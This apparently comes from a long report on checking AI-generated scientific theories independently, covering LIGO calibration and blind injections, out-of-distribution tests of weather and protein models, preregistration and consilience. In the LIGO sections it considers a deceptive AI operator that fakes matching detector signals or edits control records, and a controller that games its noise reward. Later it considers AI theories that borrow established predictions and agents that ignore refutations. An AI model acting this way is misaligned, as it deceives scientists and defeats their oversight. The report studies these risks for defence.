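All these searches combine parts whose behaviour people have already programmed into a simulator. King calls inventing a new kind of measurement a different and harder task, and argues that an open-ended AI scientist would eventually have to design new instruments and get them working. AI agents have begun to help get hardware working. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), from a University of Maryland group, describes agents that helped set up a working nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which identifies substances by how their atomic nuclei respond to radio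 waves. The spectrometer measured frequencies to within about 1 hertz.

Particle physicists want to go further by optimising several stages of an experiment together. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) proposes a loop that adjusts a detector's layout according to how well the final physics analysis performs, and Grosso and colleagues describe the mathematics that would let such a loop work backwards from the result to the hardware. This should produce better detectors, but a single wrong assumption about the signal could then affect the apparatus, the data processing and the analysis all at once.

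### Does anyone have to understand the instrument?

At first, Adhikari found the AI's detector designs incomprehensible. Even after the team simplified them, it took months to understand why one performed so well. The design sent light round an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it, probably using a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

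Readable designs would save some of this effort. In *Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short Python programs that each generate layouts for a whole family of quantum states, for example with four, six or eight particles. People can read the program to find the rule it follows, then test the rule on larger cases. Gragera Garcés (2026) points out in *Meta-design* that the model doesn't check its own output. Somebody therefore still has to verify each design.

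But people can trust an instrument without understanding it, at least over the range they have tested. Galileo had no adequate theory of the telescope when he announced the moons of Jupiter, and Johannes Kepler published the beginnings of one only later, in 1611. Understanding matters most outside the tested range, because it gives people a reason to expect the instrument to behave the same way there. How far people can trust an instrument they don't understand therefore depends largely on how much of its range they can test.

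### Pushing a mirror by a known amount

LIGO's staff calibrate the detectors with light. A separate laser, the photon calibrator, shines on a mirror at the end of an arm. Light exerts a small force when it bounces off, so varying the laser's power moves the mirror back and forth. If the power varies by an amount P at frequency f, a mirror of mass M moves by

x = 2P / (M c (2πf)²),

where c is the speed of light. (The full formula also corrects for the angle of the beam.) For a 40-kilogram mirror, a power of 1 watt and a frequency of 100 hertz, x is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, or a quarter of a proton's width. Staff compare this known motion with the motion that the detector reports.

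The accuracy of the test depends mainly on measuring the laser's power. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calibrates one power sensor for LIGO, whose staff use it to calibrate the sensors at the observatories. With these sensors, they can determine the mirror's motion to within about 0.4%. In 2021 the American and German standards institutes compared their scales of laser power for these observatories and found they agreed within their uncertainties. LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, have also tested spinning rotors whose gravity pulls on the mirror. This method doesn't depend on laser power.

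This requires no AI and would work just as well on a detector that an AI had designed. A hidden resonance, or a range of frequencies the detector is insensitive to, would show up when someone pushed the mirror at those frequencies.

Physicists can also fake a signal to test everyone and everything that handles the data after the mirror moves. In September 2010 the LIGO detectors picked up what looked like two dense objects spiralling together. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. Analysts estimated that noise would produce something like it less than once in 7,000 years, and the collaboration wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 its leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that a few colleagues had faked the signal by moving the mirrors. The other members had known that this might happen, but not when.

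The collaboration had passed the test. It had done less well in 2007, when analysts noticed a secret signal but judged it too weak to claim as a detection.

A secret signal tests an AI operator better than an ordinary calibration, which the AI might recognise. To keep it secret, people would have to send it through hardware that the AI can't monitor and make it look like something that might really occur.

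### Inputs that nobody has tried

Calibration establishes an instrument's responses only to the inputs tested. Predicting its response to any other input requires an assumption, such as that the response changes smoothly between tested inputs or that doubling the input doubles the output. Urania's narrow resonances show how badly the smoothness assumption can fail when a search has chosen a design by its performance at a list of points. People should therefore calibrate an AI-designed instrument at points that the search did not use to score it.

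Calibrated instruments can detect many new phenomena, even though no one has tested the instruments on them, because these phenomena affect an instrument in a familiar way. Argon was unknown to Rayleigh, but it pressed on his balance just as any other gas would.

LIGO is an intermediate case. Before 2015, nobody had calibrated a detector with a real gravitational wave, because nobody can make one strong enough. The team relied on general relativity, which predicts that, at LIGO's frequencies, a wave has nearly the same effect on the light as pushing the mirrors. Relying on that prediction is reasonable when testing a theory about black holes. If an AI proposed a new theory of gravity in which waves acted differently on light and mirrors, people would have to work out again how a wave's effect compares with pushing the mirrors, and they should not leave that to the same AI.

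### Collins, Franklin and the aluminium bars

Harry Collins based his account of the circularity largely on an earlier search for gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, announced that heavy aluminium cylinders in two laboratories had vibrated at the same moments, which he attributed to gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. To decide whose detectors were good, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but they were using the detectors to find out.

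Weber's critics tried to settle the dispute by calibration. They sent pulses of known energy into the cylinders and showed that their method of analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber accepted this for the test pulses but replied that real waves might have a different shape. Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that logic could not rule out this reply, because calibration assumes that the artificial signal resembles the unknown one, and the physicists disagreed partly about that. In Collins's view, the dispute ended when physicists came to treat Weber's claims as not worth pursuing, which the experiments alone had not forced them to do.

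Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, answered in "How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress" (1994). He agreed that calibration was not decisive here but listed other reasons for rejecting Weber's result. The other groups had exchanged data and tried both Weber's method of analysis and their own, and still found nothing. Weber had also made plain mistakes. He reported, for example, simultaneous signals in data from Maryland and from a group in Rochester, New York, but had misread the time zone on one set of records. The signals were four hours apart, so no single wave could have caused both.

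In that example Franklin has the stronger case. The four-hour mistake showed that Weber's analysis could produce signals from unrelated data, and people could see this without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. LIGO's analysts now deliberately shift one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that no real wave can line up, and count the apparent signals that remain. They used this method to calculate the figure of 7,000 years for the Big Dog.

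Collins's argument is still strong where a signal is new and nobody knows its shape. Franklin's reasons all depended on rival groups that had their own detectors and could examine Weber's records. If one AI designed every detector and processed all the data, physicists might no longer be able to settle such a dispute.

### A learned controller at LIGO

An AI that runs an instrument can affect the result in ways that a finished design can't. LIGO's mirrors hang like pendulums, and control systems constantly adjust them to keep them steady, but each adjustment also shakes the mirror slightly. Below 30 hertz, this control noise is the detectors' main limitation, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO*.

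*Deep Loop Shaping*, a method from Google DeepMind, Caltech and Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute, uses a neural network to steady the mirrors. The network was trained on simulations of LIGO and rewarded for keeping noise low at chosen frequencies. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory* (2025) reports that it cut control noise at the Louisiana detector more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 hertz, and up to 100-fold in parts of that range. According to GeekWire, the published result is based on about an hour of data. The developers told Physics World that they had tested their controllers repeatedly and that these worked as well on the real mirrors as in simulation. LIGO still described the method as a proof of concept when the paper came out.

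A system rewarded for low noise could score well by making the detector less sensitive to everything. There is no sign that this network did so, and the photon calibrator would reveal it, because the known push on the mirror would also look smaller. The network does one narrow job and has no connection with any theory of gravity, so it is unlikely to share an error with one.

A more general AI operator would be a bigger risk. The Big Dog showed that anyone who can move the mirrors in the right way can fool hundreds of physicists with a fake discovery. When LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in 2015, the collaboration investigated whether an insider could have planted it, partly by looking for traces in the control systems' records, which works only if the suspect can't edit them.

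Having two detectors also helps. They are about 3,000 kilometres apart, so a real wave reaches the second within 10 milliseconds of the first. If a learned controller runs only one detector, a fault in the controller won't produce a matching signal in the other. If the same AI runs both, an accidental fault will still rarely affect both at the same moment, but a deceptive AI could produce matching false signals.

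### A detector for people who distrust each other

Arms inspectors have a similar problem with instruments they can't trust. Suppose one country wants to show another that an object due for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead. Gamma rays from the object could confirm this, but the full measurement would reveal secret details of the warhead's design. Both sides need a device that takes the measurement but reports only yes or no. The inspectors worry that the device has a hidden switch that makes fakes pass, and the inspected country worries that it secretly stores the data.

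"Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons" (Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype for inspecting nuclear warheads, built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that Apple used in its early home computers. The prototype sorts gamma rays by energy and compares the resulting spectrum with one from a reference object. Nobody designing a chip in 1975 would have planted a back door in it for warhead inspections decades later. The chip also has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough for people to examine under an ordinary microscope.

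For testing an AI's theory, an old chip has the further advantage that no present-day AI system could have influenced its design. People would still have to check the rest of the device, because an old processor doesn't protect against a faulty sensor, software that falsifies readings or a fake reference object.

The processor is also extremely slow, carrying out roughly 300,000 instructions a second at one million clock cycles a second. If gamma rays arrive at 1,000 a second, it has about 300 instructions for each, enough to sort and count them. LIGO records its main signal 16,384 times a second. That would leave about 18 instructions per reading, too few for even one multiplication, because the 6502 has to build multiplication out of additions. At the Large Hadron Collider, more than 100 collisions would occur during each instruction.

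Kütt and Glaser's approach therefore suits theories that predict slow or strong effects, such as a count rate, a temperature or a weight. It can't detect rare events in large amounts of data, and a device that only compares an object with a reference can't identify anything new.

### How much each link relies on AI

The ratings differ sharply depending on whether people take over once the AI has finished the design.

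| Link | AI designs the instrument, and people build, calibrate and run it | AI also runs the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | AI replaceable if people can derive it, otherwise AI essential | The same |
| Choice of test | AI replaceable: people set the target and the score | AI replaceable if people fix the measurements in advance; AI essential if only the AI can decide fast enough what to measure |
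| Apparatus | AI replaceable: the finished instrument works without AI, and people can calibrate it | AI replaceable if ordinary controllers can take over, as at LIGO; AI essential if the instrument fails without the AI |
| Data selection | AI absent if people set the rules | AI replaceable if the raw readings survive where the AI can't alter them, otherwise AI essential |
| Analysis | AI absent if people do it with ordinary software | AI replaceable if people can repeat it from the raw readings |

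An AI-designed instrument can be an independent check even on a theory from the same AI, provided that people calibrate the instrument across the range where the theory's predictions differ from those of its rivals. The design is fixed once the search is over, so it can't change in response to a test. If an AI also runs the instrument, calibration is weaker evidence of how it will behave later, because the AI can change its behaviour in response to a test. People would have to keep sending in secret signals for as long as the experiment runs.

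## Can simple experiments under new conditions expose a false theory?

A theory that is almost exactly right in everyday conditions can be badly wrong at much higher speeds, temperatures or pressures. People can then see the error without AI, because cheap, rough equipment is enough to tell two theories apart when their predictions differ widely. LIGO, by contrast, has to be extremely sensitive because a gravitational wave moves its mirrors so little.

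### How a tiny error grows

In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². In Einstein's theory the energy is

K = mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1),

where c is the speed of light. At low speeds this is very close to

K ≈ ½mv² (1 + ¾v²/c²),

so Newton's formula is too low by a fraction of about ¾v²/c². At ten times the speed, the fraction is a hundred times as large. The full formula gives these figures:

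| Moving object | Speed as a fraction of light speed | Newton's energy is too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.0000008 | 5 parts in 10 trillion |
| Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft | 0.0006 | 0.00003% |
| Particle | 0.1 | 0.75% |
| Particle | 0.5 | 19% |
| Particle | 0.87 | 63% |
| Particle | 0.99 | 92% |

Weighing an airliner and timing its flight could not reveal the error, but measuring energy to within 5% would be enough for a particle moving at half the speed of light.

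An experiment under new conditions can expose a false theory only if the theory and its rivals predict different results under those conditions, so it matters who chooses them. Firing a cannon on a particular mountain at midnight may be new, but it wouldn't help decide between Newton's theory and Einstein's, because both predict the same flight for the ball.

### Bertozzi's electrons

Electrons are light enough to reach such speeds easily. In his 1964 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Bertozzi accelerated short bursts of electrons with a Van de Graaff generator, which builds up a high voltage, and used a linear accelerator for the highest energies. Each burst passed through a short metal tube and hit an aluminium disc 8.4 metres further on. The burst produced one electrical pulse at the tube and another at the disc, and an oscilloscope showed the delay between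 them. Light travels the 8.4 metres in 28 nanoseconds.

| Energy (million electronvolts) | Measured time (nanoseconds) | Measured speed (c = 1) | Newton's prediction | Einstein's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.3 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 30.8 | 0.91 | 1.98 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 29.2 | 0.96 | 2.42 | 0.97 |
| 4.5 | 28.4 | 0.99 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 28.0 | 1.00 | 7.66 | 1.00 |

The timing wasn't especially accurate. At 1 million electronvolts, the measured speed was about 3% below Einstein's prediction, but Newton's prediction was more than twice the measured speed.

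Bertozzi also measured the electrons' energy when they hit the target, because a defender of Newton could have replied that they had less energy than the voltage implied, perhaps because an electric field pushes fast particles less effectively. Genesee Community College's *The Ultimate Speed*, a lab sheet for students who watch his film of the experiment, explains that in two trials he measured the heat the electrons left in the target. The heat matched the energy implied by the voltage to within about 10%. Newton's formula would give the speed that Bertozzi measured at 4.5 million electronvolts only if the electrons had one-eighteenth of that energy, so a 10% error could not explain the difference. The check relied on a thermometer and a count of electrons, neither of which depends on how fast particles move.

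### An accurate model with no law of gravity

AI systems often produce a trained network instead of an equation, and nobody can tell what a network would predict in a new situation just by inspecting it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what law of gravity, if any, a network had learned. They studied the orbit model that Djajadikerta cites, whose predictions of planets' positions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

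The team then gave the network a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. They retrained it briefly on examples, had it predict the force in other cases, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made sense. In one, the force was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and did not depend on distance. The task was feasible, because the program found Newton's law every time when the network was replaced by a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

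The team also tried three language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3. For each solar system, they gave the models 10 of 450 force values, without saying that these were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor.

These experiments tested the network on a new task but not under new conditions, since the orbits were like those in the training data. They show that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without a usable law of gravity, but they don't show that networks in general can't learn one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small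 errors wouldn't build up.

After that, the result depended on how many past positions the network received. With only the last two, the network resembled Newton's approach, and the team could read the gravitational force from its internal values almost perfectly (0.999 on the same kind of scale). With 100, it resembled Kepler's approach. The team could read off the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit instead, and the force less accurately, at about 0.9.

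The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy would therefore pick the network with the narrower theory. Kepler's theory is narrower because the orbit would stop being an ellipse if a second star passed by, whereas Newton's theory would still apply, with the forces from the two stars added together. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this. They also knew to look for force. If the law were unknown, people wouldn't know what to look for inside the network, and testing its behaviour under new conditions would be more useful.

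### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can create new conditions for a learned model by removing the old ones from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They started from the years 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and made five training sets:

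- all the data
- the data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, which meant removing a quarter of it
- the data without a random quarter that contained no such cyclones
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five models on each set and tested them on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest, from 2018 to 2023.

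One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on the full data predicted that Lee would reach Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken at first, and none predicted a central pressure below 980 hectopascals. Category 5 in these data begins below 970. Results for the other storms were similar. Models trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the poor forecasts.

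Average accuracy did not reveal this problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones were as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the models weakened it towards the range they had been trained on. Similarly, *WIND* (2026) describes how AI weather models started in a warmer climate drift back towards the climate they were trained on.

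Models trained on strong cyclones in other oceans, but not in the western Pacific, did forecast some strong cyclones there, and did about as well as the full models on 3 of 13. Training on deep storms outside the tropics didn't help, probably because those storms get their energy in a different way. The models could generalize from strong tropical cyclones in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones.

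### Do newer models do better?

Newer weather models are much better at forecasting extremes. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones produces many possible forecasts instead of one. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) found that the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based global system. It also forecast wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. But its training data included a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, many of them extreme, so its success doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' question.

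*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on weather in 2022 that broke local records going back to 1979. In forecasts two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based system on record heat by 18 to 34%, on a score that covers both missed records and false alarms. For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage grew to between 55 and 62%.

That larger figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases went so far beyond the record, and much of the AI systems' advantage came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based system forecast such heat about eight times too often. In those 28 cases, three of the four AI systems did worse than the physics-based one. A local record may also be ordinary weather elsewhere in the training data, much like a strong cyclone in another ocean.

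However, Van Velthoven and colleagues give a good reason not to read too much into older failures. A model that gives a single forecast tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If researchers look only at days that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low on most of them. This explains some of the poor results for record weather, but not Sun and colleagues' result, because all their models gave single forecasts and only those trained without strong cyclones failed so badly.

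Other evaluations are also mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one AI model located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based system, but underestimated their peak winds. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), physics-based models usually score better if only the extreme events count, and AI models do if false alarms are penalized more than misses. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports better results for AI, but also recommends removing extremes from the training data and retraining, as Sun and colleagues did, to learn how much a model relies on similar past events. Nobody appears to have done that yet with the newest cyclone models.

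These tests may also share errors with the systems they judge. Three of the four systems in *Beyond the record* learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the main comparison also judged them by ERA5. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to another reconstruction, the three went from beating the physics-based system on ordinary temperature forecasts to doing 43 to 61% worse than it at two days ahead. The number of record-heat cases also fell from 5,129 to 3,514. Neither reconstruction is purely a record of thermometer readings. Readings from weather stations would be a more independent check, and anyone can compare them with a forecast.

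### Proteins with nowhere to bind

Researchers can also test a model on cases where the right answer is obvious. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four AI models, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how small molecules attach to proteins. One test used an enzyme whose pocket holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version, they altered the enzyme's sequence to remove the chemical groups that hold ATP in place. In another, they filled the pocket with bulky groups that left no room for ATP.

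The models still tended to put ATP in the old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. They had probably learned that proteins of this family bind ATP there, without learning why. People could recognize the overlaps as errors without a laboratory, because two atoms can't occupy the same space. But this kind of test can catch only errors that break known rules, and it can't show which of two physically possible theories is true.

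### Fixing the prediction before the data exist

A test under new conditions is most informative if people commit to the prediction before the data exist. They should deposit the exact theory (or the trained network), the conditions, the predicted value and its uncertainty, the method of analysis, and the results that would count as failure. Someone else should keep this record where the AI can't change it.

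Hiding existing data from the AI during the test isn't enough. An AI asked how fast Bertozzi's electrons travelled could give the right answer from its training data, even if its own theory implied a different one.

Alet and colleagues did well by this standard. They settled the design of their model using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025, retraining it each time only on earlier years. Since June 2025 they have also published live forecasts, which can't have been fitted to storms that hadn't yet happened.

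The best-known example is the test of general relativity during the solar eclipse of May 1919. Einstein's theory, finished in 1915, predicted that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun from Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, and their main results were 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to Newton's value, but they discounted it because the Sun's heat seemed to have spoiled its focus. That decision looks suspicious, since they knew what each theory predicted. The plates survived, though, and when astronomers remeasured them with a modern machine in 1979, that telescope's result rose to about 1.55.

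Einstein was lucky that his first prediction went untested. In 1911 he had published a figure of only 0.83 arcseconds for the bending of starlight by the Sun. A German expedition went to Crimea to test it at the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned the astronomers. If they had succeeded, they would probably have found about twice the predicted bending. The theory of 1915 would then have looked like a repair, and sceptics could have suspected Einstein of choosing his equations to fit the measurement.

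AI systems can make such repairs in minutes. If only one false theory in ten would pass a test, then by the earlier formula, passing it lowers the probability that a theory is false from 50% to 9%. But if the AI revises the theory after seeing the data, the new version is certain to fit them, so the probability stays at 50%.

Repairing a theory quickly also weakens later evidence for it, just as trying 20 detector settings did. If the AI submits seven false versions, there is a 52% chance that at least one will pass a fresh test of this kind. Each repair also uses up a test condition. Once researchers add strong cyclones to a weather model's training data, they can no longer use those storms to test whether it can extrapolate. A repaired theory, like Hall's law of gravity, therefore needs a test that played no part in the repair.

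*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register in which AI systems would have to enter each hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Software could make the entries automatically, so omitting one would be deliberate. The register would have to show every entry from each system, because a system that enters 100 incompatible predictions may get one right by luck.

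Some AI agents have the opposite fault and don't revise at all. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and changed their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. A deposited prediction helps too, because people can see that it failed whether or not the agent acknowledges it.

### False, or just limited?

Defenders of a theory that fails a test can say that it was never meant for those conditions. Bertozzi's experiment refuted the claim that kinetic energy equals ½mv² at every speed, but the formula is still an excellent approximation at low speeds, and engineers still use Newtonian mechanics for bridges.

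This defence is reasonable if the theory's range was stated beforehand. If an AI system narrows the range only after a failure, it has made another repair. So the deposit should also state where the theory is supposed to hold. A system could protect its theory by claiming a very small range, but then the theory would be less useful, and people would know not to rely on it outside that range.

### Who can reach the new conditions?

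Another objection is that most easily reached conditions have already been tried, and that the rest require huge machines run partly by AI. Even Bertozzi's equipment is beyond most colleges. A joking estimate in the Genesee sheet puts the price of an accelerator at about five thousand years of the physics budget.

But there are cheaper ways to study fast electrons. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Relativistic Dynamics* describes a teaching experiment that fits on a table. Radioactive strontium emits electrons, a magnet sorts them by momentum, a second device selects them by velocity, and a small detector measures their energy. The experiment works for electrons at 60 to 80% of the speed of light, where Newton's formula gives kinetic energies 28 to 52% too low. One student's value for the electron's charge-to-mass ratio was 12% off, but the data still clearly fit Einstein's theory better than Newton's.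 The American Association of Physics Teachers' *Relativistic Electrons* describes another version, in which gamma rays knock electrons loose and a detector measures the rays.

These experiments were easy to design because people already knew where Newton's theory fails. For a new theory, someone has to work out under what conditions its predictions differ from those of its rivals, and whether any bench apparatus can produce those conditions.

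Other new conditions occur naturally, such as eclipses, record heat and violent storms. The equipment can be simple, and many people can observe the same event. But researchers have to wait for events such as a Category 5 cyclone, and Sun and colleagues' 20 test storms took six years to arrive.

Tests at the highest energies need large facilities, and at the Large Hadron Collider machine-learning triggers already select some of the collisions that physicists keep. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong only at around a million billion times that machine's collision energy, so this kind of test may be impossible for a theory like Chandrasekaran's.

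### How much each link relies on AI

| Link | Bench experiment | Natural extreme | Large facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | AI absent if people can derive it from an equation | AI essential if the theory is a trained network, as with AI weather models | AI replaceable where learned simulators stand in for slower programs |
| Choice of test | AI absent if people choose the conditions | AI absent if people decide in advance which events count | AI replaceable |
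| Apparatus | AI absent: a magnet, a detector, a thermometer | AI absent: weather stations, telescopes | AI absent or replaceable |
| Data selection | AI absent: people can keep every reading | AI absent if people use the original readings | AI essential for collisions that only a learned trigger kept |
| Analysis | AI absent: the effect is large enough for simple arithmetic | AI replaceable | AI replaceable |

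Relying on AI for the prediction does less harm here than in a precision test of a number that physicists have already measured, because the AI's mistakes can't steer its prediction towards a result that doesn't exist yet. But an AI could give the established theory's prediction instead of its own theory's, and its theory would then pass the test wherever the established theory is right. People can guard against this by deriving at least one prediction from the new theory themselves, or by choosing conditions where the two theories' predictions differ.

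## Does agreement between fields still count when one AI works in all of them?

Scientists can also test a theory against facts already known in another field, which may need no new experiment. The Cambridge scholar William Whewell gave the classic account of this test in 1840. He argued that a theory gains most support when it explains facts of a different kind from those its author had in mind. He called this the consilience, or "jumping together", of inductions.

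### Two codebreakers, one key

Whewell's main example was Newton's law of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* explains that the motions of Jupiter's moons and of the planets separately led Newton to a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law then explained the tides without any new assumption. The phlogiston theory did much worse outside its original subject, because some chemists had to suppose that phlogiston had negative weight to explain why burnt metals weigh more.

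Whewell compared consilience to two people who decipher different coded messages and independently find the same key. He claimed that no false theory had ever passed this test. But *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* (Coko, 2023) points out that Whewell's own best examples, Newtonian gravity and the wave theory of light of his day, turned out not to be strictly true. The philosopher John Stuart Mill objected at the time that an inscription can have a double meaning, so a wrong reading that fits all the visible letters may fit the hidden ones too.

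Mill was right that a false theory can fit two kinds of facts. But this is unlikely to happen by accident, which is all the argument for consilience requires. The danger is that someone has fitted the theory to both kinds.

A conflict between fields is easier to interpret than agreement, because two incompatible conclusions can't both be true. One such conflict exposed an error in the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured the charge by watching charged oil drops move through air, and published a value in 1917. Physicists used his value to calculate the spacing of atoms in crystals, and from that spacing they calculated the wavelengths of X-rays. These wavelengths could hardly contradict Millikan's value, because they were calculated from it.

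From 1925 physicists measured X-ray wavelengths directly with finely ruled gratings, so they could work backwards from the wavelengths to the electron's charge. Their value was about 0.6% higher than Millikan's, a difference of about six times his stated uncertainty. The cause was his figure for the viscosity of air, which was about 0.4% too low. The two fields had agreed for years only because X-ray physicists had used Millikan's charge in their own calculations.

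### A speed measured without light

In the 1850s physicists had two units for electric charge. The electrostatic unit was defined by the force between charges at rest. That force is q²/r² for two equal charges q at a distance r, so q² has the dimensions of force × distance². The electromagnetic unit was defined by the force between currents. The square of a current has the dimensions of a force, and charge is current multiplied by time, so in this system q² has the dimensions of force × time². Dividing the first q² by the second gives distance²/time², so the ratio between the two measures of the same charge has the dimensions of a speed.

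In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured this ratio. They stored charge in a condenser and calculated the amount in electrostatic units from the condenser's capacity and voltage. They then discharged the condenser through a galvanometer to measure the same charge in electromagnetic units.

Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in 1849 by shining a beam between the teeth of a spinning wheel at a mirror more than eight kilometres away. When the wheel turned fast enough, the next tooth blocked the returning light.

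In *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), James Clerk Maxwell compared the results. In his theory, a disturbance in electric and magnetic fields travels at the speed given by the electrical ratio.

| Method | Speed (metres per second) | Difference from the electrical value |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Kohlrausch's condenser | 310,740,000 | |
| Fizeau's toothed wheel | 314,858,000 | +1.3% |
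| Léon Foucault's rotating mirror | 298,000,000 | −4.1% |
| Apparent shift of the stars as the Earth moves | 308,000,000 | −0.9% |

Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

The match with Fizeau was partly luck. The modern value is 299,792,458 metres per second, so the electrical figure was 3.7% too high and Fizeau's was 5% too high. The match looked even closer in an 1861 letter to Michael Faraday, quoted by Today in Science History, in which Maxwell gave Fizeau's speed as 193,118 miles per second, within 0.02% of the electrical value. The figure in the 1865 paper is equivalent to about 195,600 miles per second, so the number in the letter was probably a mistake.

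Agreement to within a few per cent was still impressive. Suppose that, if Maxwell's theory were false, the electrical ratio could have been anywhere from a tenth of the speed of light to ten times it, with each doubling equally likely. The chance of the ratio falling as close to Foucault's speed of light as it did would have been about 2%. The range is arbitrary, but a wider one would make the coincidence less likely.

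### What could have spoiled the comparison

The argument works only if nobody adjusted one body of evidence to fit the other. Maxwell wrote of the electrical measurement that "the only use made of light in the experiment was to see the instruments." Foucault had used no electricity or magnetism. Weber had no reason to steer his result towards the speed of light, since, according to Merz (1906), he seems to have seen no physical meaning in the resemblance. He published his constant in a form √2 times larger, about 439 million metres per second, which didn't look like the speed of light.

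The experiments did share the metre and the second, but an error in either unit would have changed both speeds in the same proportion and so would not have affected the comparison.

Maxwell's theory is easier to suspect than the experiments. He first derived the speed from a mechanical model of spinning cells in an elastic medium, and the physicist Pierre Duhem later accused him of altering a formula of elasticity to get the right answer. Maxwell told Faraday that he had worked out his formulae before seeing Weber's number, and in 1865 he derived the speed again without the model. The suspicion matters because choosing among versions of a formula, like choosing among detector settings, makes an accidental match more likely. With ten plausible versions, differing by factors such as √2 or 2, the chance rises from about 2% to about 17%.

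Astronomers were less careful with Sirius B, a small, dense companion of the star Sirius. In the 1920s Arthur Eddington calculated from general relativity that gravity should redden its light as much as if the star were receding at about 20 kilometres per second. He asked Walter Adams to check, and Adams reported 21. The true figure is about 80. Eddington had greatly overestimated the star's size, and light from Sirius had contaminated Adams's measurements. General relativity was right, but the prediction and the measurement that seemed to confirm it here were both wrong. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) includes Adams's claim among its warnings.

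### When one AI has read both literatures

An AI system trained on the literature of both fields is in Adams's position from the start, because its training data already include the answer that researchers in each field expect from the other. General-purpose language models are trained on papers from every science. Cornelio and colleagues also describe specialised models such as NatureLM, which was trained on molecules, proteins, DNA, RNA and materials together.

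Suppose such a system had read Weber and Fizeau and someone asked it for a theory of electricity. Its training would favour formulae consistent with what it had read, so it might never produce versions that gave the wrong speed for light. Its theory would then "predict" the right speed, but readers of the derivation might not be able to tell whether that speed followed from the theory or had helped to select it.

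The same knowledge can affect the data. An AI analyst that expects a certain value may look harder for faults in a result that differs from it, as the agents in the Higgs boson analysis may have done. If a table in one field lacks a number, the system may supply one that suits its theory. Researchers in the other field may then build on that number, as X-ray physicists built on Millikan's charge.

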